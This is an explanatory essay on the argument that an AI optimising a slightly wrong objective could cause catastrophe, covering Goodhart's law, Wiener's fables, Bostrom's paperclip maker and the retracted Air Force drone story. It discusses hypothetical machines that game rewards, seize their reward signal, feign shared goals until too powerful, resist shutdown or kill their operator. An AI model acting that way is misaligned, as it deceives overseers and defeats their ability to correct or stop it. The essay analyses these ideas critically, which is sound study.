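# Runaway pursuit of a misspecified goal as an argument for fearing advanced AI

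## The argument and the terms it uses

According to a common argument for fearing advanced AI, a machine with a slightly wrong goal and enough ability to pursue it will do great harm. In this scenario, the machine follows instructions that differ a little from what people wanted, and it need not malfunction or bear anyone ill will.

Suppose that the owner of a glassworks hands the running of the plant to a machine, with the instruction to make as many jars a week as it can. A jar costs 40p to make and sells for £1. Customers will buy up to 10,000 a week, and the plant has been making 6,000, for a weekly profit of £3,600. The machine cuts idle hours and clears a bottleneck, output climbs to 10,000 jars and profit to £6,000, and the owner is delighted. The machine carries on. At 16,000 jars the cost of unsold stock has pulled profit back to £3,600, at 25,000 the owner earns nothing, and from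 there he pays for each new record out of his savings until they run out. (The case adapts one that the mathematician Norbert Wiener told about a bottle factory.)

The jar count is the machine's *objective*, which is what people set or train a system to achieve, often written as a score for the system to maximize. The owner's *true goal* is what he wants, whether or not he can state it. Profit is close to it, though he presumably would not want profit if making it poisoned a river, and he never thought to say so. A *proxy* is an objective or measure that stands in for the true goal but differs from it in some way. The jar count was a good proxy while customers bought every jar. *Misspecification* is the difference between the machine's objective and the true goal.

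*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a variant of searching a set of options for an option *a* that gets a high score, f(*a*), from a function f. In the simplest case the optimiser takes the highest-scoring option, written arg max f(*a*). In the glassworks, the machine works with f while the owner cares about a different function, V, and the option that scores highest on f may rank far down on V. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores on f. A manager who keeps the most productive of three shift patterns applies little pressure, while a machine that searches through three million ways of running the plant applies a great deal. The objective stayed the same throughout, but the owner gained from light pressure and lost everything to heavy pressure. *Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy past the point at which the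 true goal stops improving, which here is 10,000 jars.

A cruder failure is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, the machine might learn that the counter at the end of the line will count the same jar twice, and send jars round in a loop.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the gap between a proxy and a true goal, comes from British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated how much money people and firms wanted to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping the direct limits on bank lending that had applied almost continuously since 1939. It reasoned that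 if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could control it.

In the two years after the 1971 reform, bank lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the estimated relationship broke down. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform. Banks now competed hard for deposits and raised their deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back, which inflates the money total much as the looping jars inflate the count. Narrow money, a tighter measure, kept to its old pattern. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the measure that failed worst was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator.

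That observation lay behind a remark Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, credits his paper there with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. A later version, which *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes from his 1984 book, is stronger, with "will collapse" in place of "will tend to collapse".

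Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity the law describes may be genuine, rather than a fluke in the data, and still depend heavily on the institutions in place at the time. British money demand was predictable under lending limits, and the Bank then cited that predictability as a reason to remove the limits. Similarly, more jars did mean more profit at 6,000 a week.

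Most people now quote the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) about the auditing of British universities, and drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. McIntyre (2000) rightly calls her version more succinct and more general than the original, since it leaves out government and statistics and covers any measure and any target. Strathern also came closer than Goodhart to a claim about harm, since she complained that audit had taken on a "runaway character" and endangered the university life it was supposed to check.

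Goodhart's law holds that people pick a quantity because it tracks something they care about, and that it tracks that thing less well once somebody works to move it. The law is not specific to machines and does not predict disaster. Goodhart explained the effect mainly by the reactions of people, who adjust their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set it may overlook the manipulation because they would like to report a success. In the glassworks, the machine's own search does the damage without anyone reacting in this way. Later writers have distinguished several types of Goodhart effect. The law also does not specify how far a measure will drift, or whether the thing measured gets any worse. Broad money became a poor guide to inflation, but that does not mean watching it caused inflation.

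### The five premises

An argument for fearing advanced AI therefore needs much that the law does not provide. The full argument is as follows.

- Premise 1, the gap: any objective people can write down or train into a machine differs from their true goal.
- Premise 2, divergence: optimised hard enough, such an objective makes things worse by the true goal.
- Premise 3, severity: with enough capability, the loss becomes a catastrophe.
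- Premise 4, resistance: the machine has reasons to prevent people from correcting it, and is able to.
- Premise 5, pursuit: the machines being built will pursue an objective in this single-minded way.
- Conclusion: once these machines are capable enough, they will cause a catastrophe that people cannot stop.

The conclusion is conditional. None of the premises says that machines will become capable enough, or when. The argument also needs all five at once, so modest doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise four chances in five, assuming that the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

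The glassworks story covers only the first two premises, and it assumes them without arguing for them. The loss is one man's savings, which is not a catastrophe. The owner could have walked in at 12,000 jars and switched the machine off, and nothing in the story gives the machine a way to stop him. The story also has no bearing on whether anyone would build a machine that attends only to the number of jars.

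Goodhart's law supports the same parts of the argument as the story does. It assumes the gap described in Premise 1 and offers many examples of it, though examples of measures that fell short do not prove that every possible objective must. It also gives some support to Premise 2, but that premise is stronger than the law, because it claims that results get worse by the standard of the true goal, not just that the measure stops tracking them. The law does not support the premises about severity, resistance and pursuit, which need separate evidence. Someone could accept the law without reservation, having seen it at work in schools, hospitals and central banks, and still find in it no reason to expect a catastrophe from AI.

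The five premises are a reconstruction, and other people divide the argument differently. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state it explicitly in four steps and give a reason for each.

- A1: attempts to specify human values "are going to be imperfect", because concepts such as happiness or being alive rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics and so hard to define formally.
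- A2: without additional constraints, a misspecified goal will "create instrumental incentives to disrupt the environment", because a machine can modify almost anything in it or take it apart for resources.
- A3: such disruption, taken to the extreme, would end in human extinction, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. People are also likely to object to the disruption, which can make it useful to wipe them out beforehand.
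- A4: restrictions on what the machine may do "will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent", because the world offers so many ways round them.

For A4 they list four such ways, and illustrate them with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could talk a person into acting for it outside the circle, build a second robot to which the order does not apply, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

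A1 restates Premise 1 and adds a reason for it. A4 covers the second half of Premise 4, the machine's ability to resist, while its reasons for resisting come from A2 and from the remark in A3 about people who object. A2 and A3 together correspond to Premise 3, with extinction in place of catastrophe. More surprisingly, no step is devoted to Premise 2, even though the four steps support a hypothesis called "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". In this version, the harm comes from acquiring resources. The jar machine is dangerous because it would melt down the town for glass, and the owner's unsold stock hardly matters.

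Kovarik and colleagues also deliberately omit premise 5. They assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and leave open whether such agents are realistic. They take no position on whether the argument is sound, and they present it as representative of existing arguments without claiming it is the best. They wanted to work out what a formal model would have to contain before anyone could use it to test the argument's steps.

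Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI, without a principled limit, is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. Their argument starts from a gap between the intended goal and what the trained model does. The gap comes partly from misspecification and partly from training, which uses finite data and a limited model and stops before it reaches the best solution, so the trained model would fall short even of a perfect objective. Strong optimisation pressure then turns the gap into a Goodhart failure. They don't try to derive a loss of control from Goodhart's law alone, but also rely on instrumental convergence. An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, and instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental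 ones, such as resources and continued operation. Maier and colleagues state their conclusion as conditional on this step, and acknowledge that critics dispute whether it is inevitable.

### Wrong goals and fixed goals

A *fixed goal* is an objective that the system neither revises nor lets others revise while it acts. Being fixed is a different defect from being wrong, though discussions of the argument easily confuse the two.

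A goal must meet both halves of the definition to count as fixed. A thermostat never revises its target temperature, but its goal is not fixed in this sense because anyone can turn the dial. The jar machine's goal is not fixed either, as the story stands, because an owner who notices the stock piling up can change the instruction from jars made to jars sold. Jars sold is also a proxy, and if the machine responds by selling below cost, the owner can change the instruction again. He may never find an objective that matches his true goal, but he can still avoid bankruptcy because each error lasts only until he notices it. If the goal were fixed, his first mistake would be permanent. A fixed goal can also do harm when the objective was right at first, for example if the owner decides a year later that he would rather make windows.

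Premise 1 concerns whether the goal is wrong, and Premises 4 and 5 concern whether it stays fixed. The two are connected. A new instruction would mean fewer jars by the machine's current count, so a machine that looks far enough ahead has an instrumental reason to keep the old one. Whether it can act on that reason depends partly on where the instruction is stored. Demski and Garrabrant stress that a real machine is part of the world it acts on, whereas the simple picture of optimisation puts it outside, like someone playing a video game. The jar counter, the file that holds the instruction and the off switch are all objects in the factory, so anything that can rearrange the factory can reach them. Demski and Garrabrant use the word *corrigibility* for the property an owner would want here, which is that the machine lets people modify it despite the incentive not to.

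It can be hard to tell whether a goal is fixed. One proposal for avoiding the problem of a fixed, misspecified goal is to keep updating the objective, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. But Kovarik and colleagues point out that the updating process can itself be a target, since a system under continuous training of this kind is in effect maximising human approval over the long term. Approval is also a proxy, and it remains the target however many times people rate the outputs.

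## Stories of machines that harm people to reach a stated goal

The story of the glassworks goes back to a lecture given in Chicago in December 1959 by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener wanted to correct the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its operators can therefore step in and change its course at any time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) replied with the example of checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

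Wiener allowed that people might eventually work out how any machine behaves, but he worried that they would do so only after the machine had finished. An off switch does not remove this problem, because somebody has to know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

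Wiener illustrated the point with fables about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and it nearly drowns him before his master returns. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's books. The bottle factory behind the glassworks story is a modern version, in which the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Neither the broom nor the factory resists anyone, and the owner could presumably have halted production at any time in those six months if he had known he needed to.

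W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" is a grimmer tale, in which a man receives exactly the sum he wishes for and the harm lies entirely in how it reaches him. He acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200 in consolation. The father wishes for his son's return, but when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away.

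Wiener thought that such tales assume "that the agencies of magic are literal-minded". This fits the broom better than some of his other examples. He also cites the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie and finds that it has vowed to destroy him. That genie is hostile, and nobody has worded a wish badly. Jacobs's paw is also set against its users, since the holy man who put the spell on it wanted to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post by the researcher Katja Grace for an online reading group, distinguishes these genies from literal agents. Genies in fiction look for ways to trick the person making the wish, whereas a literal agent does exactly what achieves the goal and violates unstated wishes as a side effect. The argument about AI needs only a literal agent, so people who find the monkey's paw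 persuasive may be responding to malice that the argument doesn't require.

Of Wiener's examples, the war game is the closest to present-day AI. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime, so its makers would have to train it on a game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country. The example also shows why sensible people would train a machine on a proxy when practising on the real task is too dangerous.

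Wiener attached a condition to his warning that is easier to forget than the tales. He wrote that people "had better be quite sure" they have put the right purpose into a machine if they cannot interfere with it once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to get the information they need to step in before it is done. If the machine is slow, or people can undo its work, somebody can correct a wrong purpose.

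Wiener's argument effectively does without Premise 4, resistance, because the harm is complete before the machine's operators notice it. The harm is therefore limited to what the machine can finish in that time, and its severity depends less on how wrong the purpose is than on what people have connected the machine to. A machine running a bottle factory can ruin one firm with six months of surplus bottles, while one connected to nuclear weapons could destroy a country in a few minutes.

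Wiener came closer to the idea of resistance in a passage about slavery. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman owners. The comparison is suggestive, but a Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener does not explain why a machine with a set purpose would come to dominate anyone.

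### Midas and the Riemann hypothesis

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the story of King Midas to show how a stated goal can leave out something people care about. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to gold as well. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell described the problem mathematically. He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may improve it slightly. If people care about one of those variables, as Midas cares about being able to eat, they may find the result terrible.

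The story of Midas is an imperfect illustration because it has no machine searching for ways to produce more gold. Midas's touch works the same way every time. Wiener's condition also does not hold in Ovid's version, the best known, because the god who granted the wish lets Midas wash the touch off in a river.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in which the wish itself is reasonable. The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, credits him with suggesting that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Mathematicians want to know whether the hypothesis is true, and the machine is trying to find out. A better way of checking the proof would not prevent the harm, which comes from the resources the machine uses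 to find it. The example still has a gap in the sense of Premise 1, because the mathematicians also wanted to preserve the planet and did not say so.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maker in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He mentions the paperclip maker twice, for different purposes.

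The first mention of the paperclip example supports the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom finds it quite plausible that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no urge to free itself. He finds it just as possible that one could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Nobody has made an error in this version, and paperclips are only an example of something a mind could want.

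Bostrom's second mention of the paperclip maker comes in a list of risks. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the machine's goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say what the programmers were trying to build or what their mistake was, so the passage shows how much damage a wrong goal could do but not how the goal came to be wrong. He also describes the mistake as big, whereas the argument is usually that a small one would be enough.

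The 2003 paper is more optimistic than its most famous example. Bostrom suggests that people could reduce the danger of a badly worded request by asking the superintelligence to help work out what they really meant. He concludes that the best course is probably to build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

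By the time of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had become much less confident that better wording would help. The book describes several "malignant" failures, which Grace summarizes as those involving human extinction. Such failures leave no second chance, and they can happen only after considerable success in building the machine, because one that barely works could not take over. The legal philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in detail in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

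In *perverse instantiation*, the machine achieves the goal people gave it in a way they did not foresee and would hate. Suppose its goal is to make people smile. The programmers expect it to tell jokes, but the machine paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, because this is quicker and more reliable. The programmers then rule out direct interference with facial muscles, so the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they give up on smiles and ask it to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each correction rules out only the methods that somebody has thought of. Bostrom's explanation is that people's habits of thought stop them from even considering options like paralysis or electrodes, and a machine may lack those habits.

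One objection is that any machine clever enough to do this would know what people had meant. Bostrom agrees that it probably would, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It could use its knowledge of their intentions to pretend to share them until it was too powerful to stop. Danaher warns that this possibility has "significant epistemic costs". If good behaviour might always be a pretence, it cannot count as evidence of a good goal, and it becomes hard to say what could. He also cites Richard Loosemore, who argues that the problem depends on one style of AI design that nobody has to follow.

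In *infrastructure profusion*, the machine converts a large part of the reachable universe into equipment for a goal that seemed harmless. Bostrom places the paperclip maker here, along with the Riemann hypothesis machine, which in his version turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. His third example is a machine that aims to maximise its own future reward signal, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Programmers could easily write this objective down, unlike "make us happy". The machine might seize control of the signal and fix it at its highest value, a form of reward hacking that researchers call *wireheading*. It could still be dangerous after that, because someone could cut the signal off later, and the machine would have a use for whatever resources would protect it.

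All of these goals involve getting as much of something as possible, but Bostrom argues that asking for a modest number may not solve the problem. His example in the book is a million paperclips, and Grace makes the same point with ten.

Suppose that the machine scores 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that it always takes the action with the highest expected score. After making ten paperclips, it cannot be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or have a faulty camera. It gives success a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is very small, so its expected score if it halts is 1 − ε. If it counts the paperclips again or makes a spare, the chance of failure falls to a smaller number ε′, and the expected score rises to 1 − ε′. The improvement may be only one part in a billion, but halting is never the best option, because the objective gives no weight to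 the steel used or to anyone's convenience. Bostrom imagines the machine building an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the score counting nothing except paperclips. If each further check lowered the machine's score by even a millionth of a point, it would stop once it expected a check to add less than that. Another possible fix is to let the machine stop when it is, for example, 95 per cent sure it has succeeded. Bostrom replies that it might still choose a strange way of reaching 95 per cent. Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of this, because it is so hard to say which far-fetched possibilities to take seriously with a machine far cleverer than people.

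One reader who replied to Grace argued that anyone who knows how to specify "make ten paperclips" should also know how to add "and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine fails to understand instructions. It works less well as a way to specify an objective, because a programmer can check for ten paperclips with a camera but has no comparable test for whether the world is going on as usual.

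### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The society's published account of the talk seemed to show that one of these stories had come true, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) reproduces the passage that caused the alarm.

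According to the society's account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In training, the drone had earned points for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator refused permission, and the drone did not get the points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then taught the system that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it began to destroy the communication tower that the operator used to send refusals.

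The account spread widely online, and on 2 June the society added a correction to its website (Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation*). Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke", that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, confirmed that no such simulation had taken place (Air Force Times, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). The War Zone pointed out that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at one base, but Hamilton worked at that base and had withdrawn the claim himself.

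The story does not hold together well even as a thought experiment. The War Zone asked how the drone could attack anything without permission if a human had to approve every strike, and why its designers would deduct points for attacks on their own side instead of making such attacks impossible. If the drone needs approval before it can fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would prevent it from earning any more points. Both attacks make sense only if the drone may fire whenever it has not been told no. Requiring explicit approval would remove the motive for both, at least until the drone learned to forge that approval.

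Still, in this story, unlike Wiener's and Minsky's, the machine attacks the person trying to stop it, because stopping would lower its score. Russell makes the same point more simply with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone has switched it off. Like the programmers who wanted people to smile, the drone's trainers make the mistake of forbidding one harmful method, and the machine moves on to the next.

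### Which stories are about a faulty proxy

These stories describe four different faults, though they usually appear together as if they had the same lesson. In some, people measure the wrong thing. In others, the task has no stopping point, the instructions fail to rule out harmful means, or the machine resists interruption. The table lists the main fault in each story and whether the story shows a proxy failing as Goodhart's law describes. In that kind of failure, the proxy tracks the true goal until something works to raise the proxy.

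| Story | Main fault | Proxy failure in Goodhart's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorcerer's apprentice | No stopping point | No. The broom repeats one task and does not select for anything. |
| Bottle factory | Wrong thing measured, with no stopping point | Yes. Output tracks profit until customers have enough bottles. |
| Monkey's paw | Harmful means not ruled out | No. The father wanted £200 and received £200. |
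| War game | Wrong thing measured | Yes. Points stand in for the national interest. |
| King Midas | Wrong thing measured | Partly. Gold stands in for a good life, but nothing searches for ways to get more of it. |
| Riemann hypothesis machine | Harmful means not ruled out | No. People want the answer that the machine is looking for. |
| Paperclips as an arbitrary goal | Resists interruption | No. The paperclips do not stand in for anything. |
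| Paperclips through a design mistake | No stopping point, and harmful means not ruled out | Unclear. Bostrom does not say what the programmers wanted. |
| Ten paperclips | No stopping point | No. Ten is the number that people asked for and wanted. |
| "Make us smile" | Wrong thing measured | Yes. Smiles track happiness until something forces them. |
| Seized reward signal | Wrong thing measured | Yes. The signal tracks good work until the machine controls it. |
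| Air Force drone | Resists interruption | Partly. Points track success until the operator refuses a strike. |

Only four of the twelve stories are clear cases of Goodhart's law. The others could be counted too if any objective that leaves out something people care about is a proxy. On that view, "solve the Riemann hypothesis" is a proxy for "solve the Riemann hypothesis and leave the Earth alone". That is a legitimate use of the word, but it makes the law true of these cases by definition. The evidence for the law from central banks and universities has little bearing on a machine that pursues exactly what its makers wanted and causes harm they never thought to rule out.

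The distinction matters because the faults call for different remedies. A better measure of happiness would improve the machine that makes people smile, at least for a while, but a better measure of paperclips would not change the machine that never stops counting them. In the stories that end with the loss of the whole Earth, the measure usually has not failed. Minsky's machine and Bostrom's paperclip maker do their damage by taking resources. Among the clear Goodhart cases, the bottle factory ends in one bankruptcy, and the war game ends in disaster because people have connected the machine to nuclear weapons. A machine that pursues its reward signal threatens everyone only when it starts gathering resources to protect that signal.

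### Runaway rationality

Most of the machines in these stories share *runaway rationality*, efficient reasoning about means with no check on the end. The paperclip maker reasons extremely well about metals, factories and human opposition. It never considers whether the universe needs more paperclips, because it judges every question, including whether to carry on, by how many paperclips would result.

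In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the underlying claim the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If this is right, making a machine more intelligent would not by itself give it better goals, but would make it more effective at reaching bad ones.

A machine like this need not be stupid, though many people feel it would have to be. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* accepts that such behaviour would be stupid in a human being, because it would sacrifice other things that people value for their own sake, such as life, love and variety. Someone who spent every waking hour making paperclips would get hungry and miss his friends, and these other wants would limit how many he made. Other people would also check him by complaining or refusing to sell him more wire. A machine with a single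 goal has no competing goals to limit it, so any check must come from outside, and a powerful enough machine can ignore outside checks too.

The thesis covers only which combinations are possible. Whether anyone will build a machine with a single goal is the subject of Premise 5. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Grace quotes, starts from almost the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that goals are separate from intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so he sees no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want power. He suspects that people who do expect it are projecting the psychology of aggressive men. Bostrom would agree that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, but he claims that a machine could seek power as an instrumental goal, without desiring it for its own sake. The two men disagree about this last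 claim, and stories about paperclips can't show which of them is right.

Language models have changed which version of this fear is plausible. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls worrying around 2015 that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a beautiful house of cards because it lacked the information that people value such things. By 2024 the company's Gemini model could immediately predict that the owner would probably want to keep the house of cards. Dragan still worried that this information is not part of the objective that machines are trained to optimise.

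Dragan also points out that a machine is in one way safer if it wrongly believes that people want what it is doing. It would not try to hide its actions, so people would have plenty of chances to correct it, whereas a machine that knows they would object has a reason to deceive them. Bostrom's smile machine knows that people would object, but the apprentice's broom does not. Evidence that modern systems understand instructions well therefore counts against the story of the broom but not against Bostrom's.

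### Whether invented cases are evidence

People who dismiss these fears often say that they come from fiction. Dragan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wants policy to rest on "science, not science fiction". This is a serious objection, because a writer chooses how a story ends and could just as easily have the paperclip maker ask whether its owner has enough. A vivid story also makes an outcome feel more likely without being evidence for it. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) argues that AI catastrophe is easy to imagine, but that a great deal would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for it to happen.

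Many people took the invented drone account for a real test result, presumably in part because it matched what they already expected. In his correction, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need one to see that the result was "a plausible outcome". He may be right, but an experiment is how one would find out, and the trouble with the rule about permission suggests that plausibility is not always easy to judge by reasoning alone.

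In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who try to imagine superintelligence end up describing unrestrained capitalism, because that is how their own companies behave. He discussed Elon Musk's example of a machine built to pick strawberries that covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be so brilliant and yet unable to step back and consider whether its plan was a good idea, but then concluded that corporations already behave this way.

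The story could be true even if Chiang is right about where it comes from. His comparison may even help the argument, since it offers real cases in which the single-minded pursuit of a target harms people whose interests the target leaves out. It helps the rest of the argument less, because although companies have done a great deal of damage, laws, unions, rivals and their own employees restrain them, and governments can break them up. Bostrom had already rejected the comparison in 2003, arguing that corporations are not integrated enough to count as single intellects and that they do worse than individual people at many things, such as holding a conversation. A machine without those weaknesses might escape the restraints that work on companies, but the example of companies cannot show that it would.

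Defenders reply that the stories were never meant as evidence. According to another reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the goal of making paperclips is there "for illustrative purposes", because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, arouse no strong feelings. People still disagree about what exactly the story illustrates. In the defenders' view, it shows how a mechanism would work, and the reasons for believing in the mechanism have to come from elsewhere, such as the mathematics of optimisation or the behaviour of existing systems.

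This reply is sound, but it limits what the stories can show. A single coherent case, even an invented one, can refute a claim about what must happen. The Riemann hypothesis machine is a good answer to the claim that a harmless goal always makes for a harmless machine, and the smile machine is a good answer to the claim that any machine clever enough to understand people will do as they intended. Neither story supports a claim about what will happen, or how often. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* tries to supply evidence for such claims by pairing each of thirteen fears about superintelligence with real cases in which a similar pattern has caused serious harm. Real cases are better evidence than fables, but precedents from before the age of capable AI involve people and their institutions, or much simpler technology, so someone still has to show that the pattern carries over to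 a machine.

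## When optimising a proxy stops serving the true goal

The stories depend on two assumptions, that a machine's objective differs from what people want (Premise 1) and that pursuing this objective hard makes things worse (Premise 2). Premise 1 rests on fairly general facts about human goals. Premise 2 is harder to judge, but researchers have worked out some of the conditions under which it holds and measured its effects in simple cases.

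### Why almost every objective is a proxy

A machine can optimise only a score it can calculate, and people's goals rarely come in that form. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of being a good scientist. Nobody knows how to calculate that, so institutions look at the impact of a scientist's work instead. Impact is hard to measure too, so they count citations.

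Maier and colleagues argue that gaps like this are inevitable, because human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many unusual cases unsettled. They add that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent. In experiments, people's choices systematically break the rules they would have to follow for any single score to represent them. People and cultures also disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical.

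If an owner's wishes contradict each other, no written objective can match them, which supports Premise 1. But it also becomes unclear what "worse by the true goal" means, which complicates Premise 2. In practice this probably doesn't defeat the argument, because people who can't agree on what a good life is mostly agree that paralysed faces and bankrupt factories are bad.

Learning the objective from people still leaves a gap between the proxy and the true goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, and then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the system then maximises a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. The paper cites a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who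 find that feedback is sparse, that raters are inconsistent and often not experts, and that the reward model learns from a small sample of possible behaviour, and who consider these limitations fundamental rather than engineering defects.

A reward model can also learn the wrong features. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate leaves with insects, because the insects in its training photographs usually sat on leaves. More ratings would bring a reward model closer to the raters' judgments but not correct the raters' mistakes.

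Premise 1 has exceptions, mostly in games, where people invented the goal and wrote it down. A chess player wants checkmate, for example, and the rules of chess define checkmate completely. But once a machine can affect anything beyond the board, the player has other wishes that the rules don't cover. For machines that act in the world, Premise 1 is about as secure as any step in the argument.

The gap between a proxy and the true goal may not matter, though. An optimiser uses its objective only to rank options, so an objective that gives every option twice its true value always picks the same option as the true goal. Even an objective that ranks some options wrongly may do no harm. People choose hotels by reviews and job applicants by exam results, and generally do better than if they had chosen at random. So every objective could be a proxy without Premise 2 being true of any of them.

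*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Joar Skalse and others, who call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Skalse and his colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee that a proxy is unhackable, except in trivial cases. Because their proof covers every possible way of behaving, it shows that harmful changes exist but leaves open whether an optimiser will find one and how much would be lost if it did.

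### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

- *Regressional*: anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people do tend to be better at basketball, but the team will play less well than its height suggests.
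- *Extremal*: selection leads to conditions unlike those in which people saw the proxy track the goal. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, but nobody can make it rain by carrying one.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. According to a story about colonial India, which may not be true, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more of them.

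These mechanisms have different effects on the true goal. The tall basketball team is still better than a random one, and the umbrella has no effect on the rain. The reward for cobras makes the problem worse. Extremal failures could help or harm the true goal, depending on the extreme conditions.

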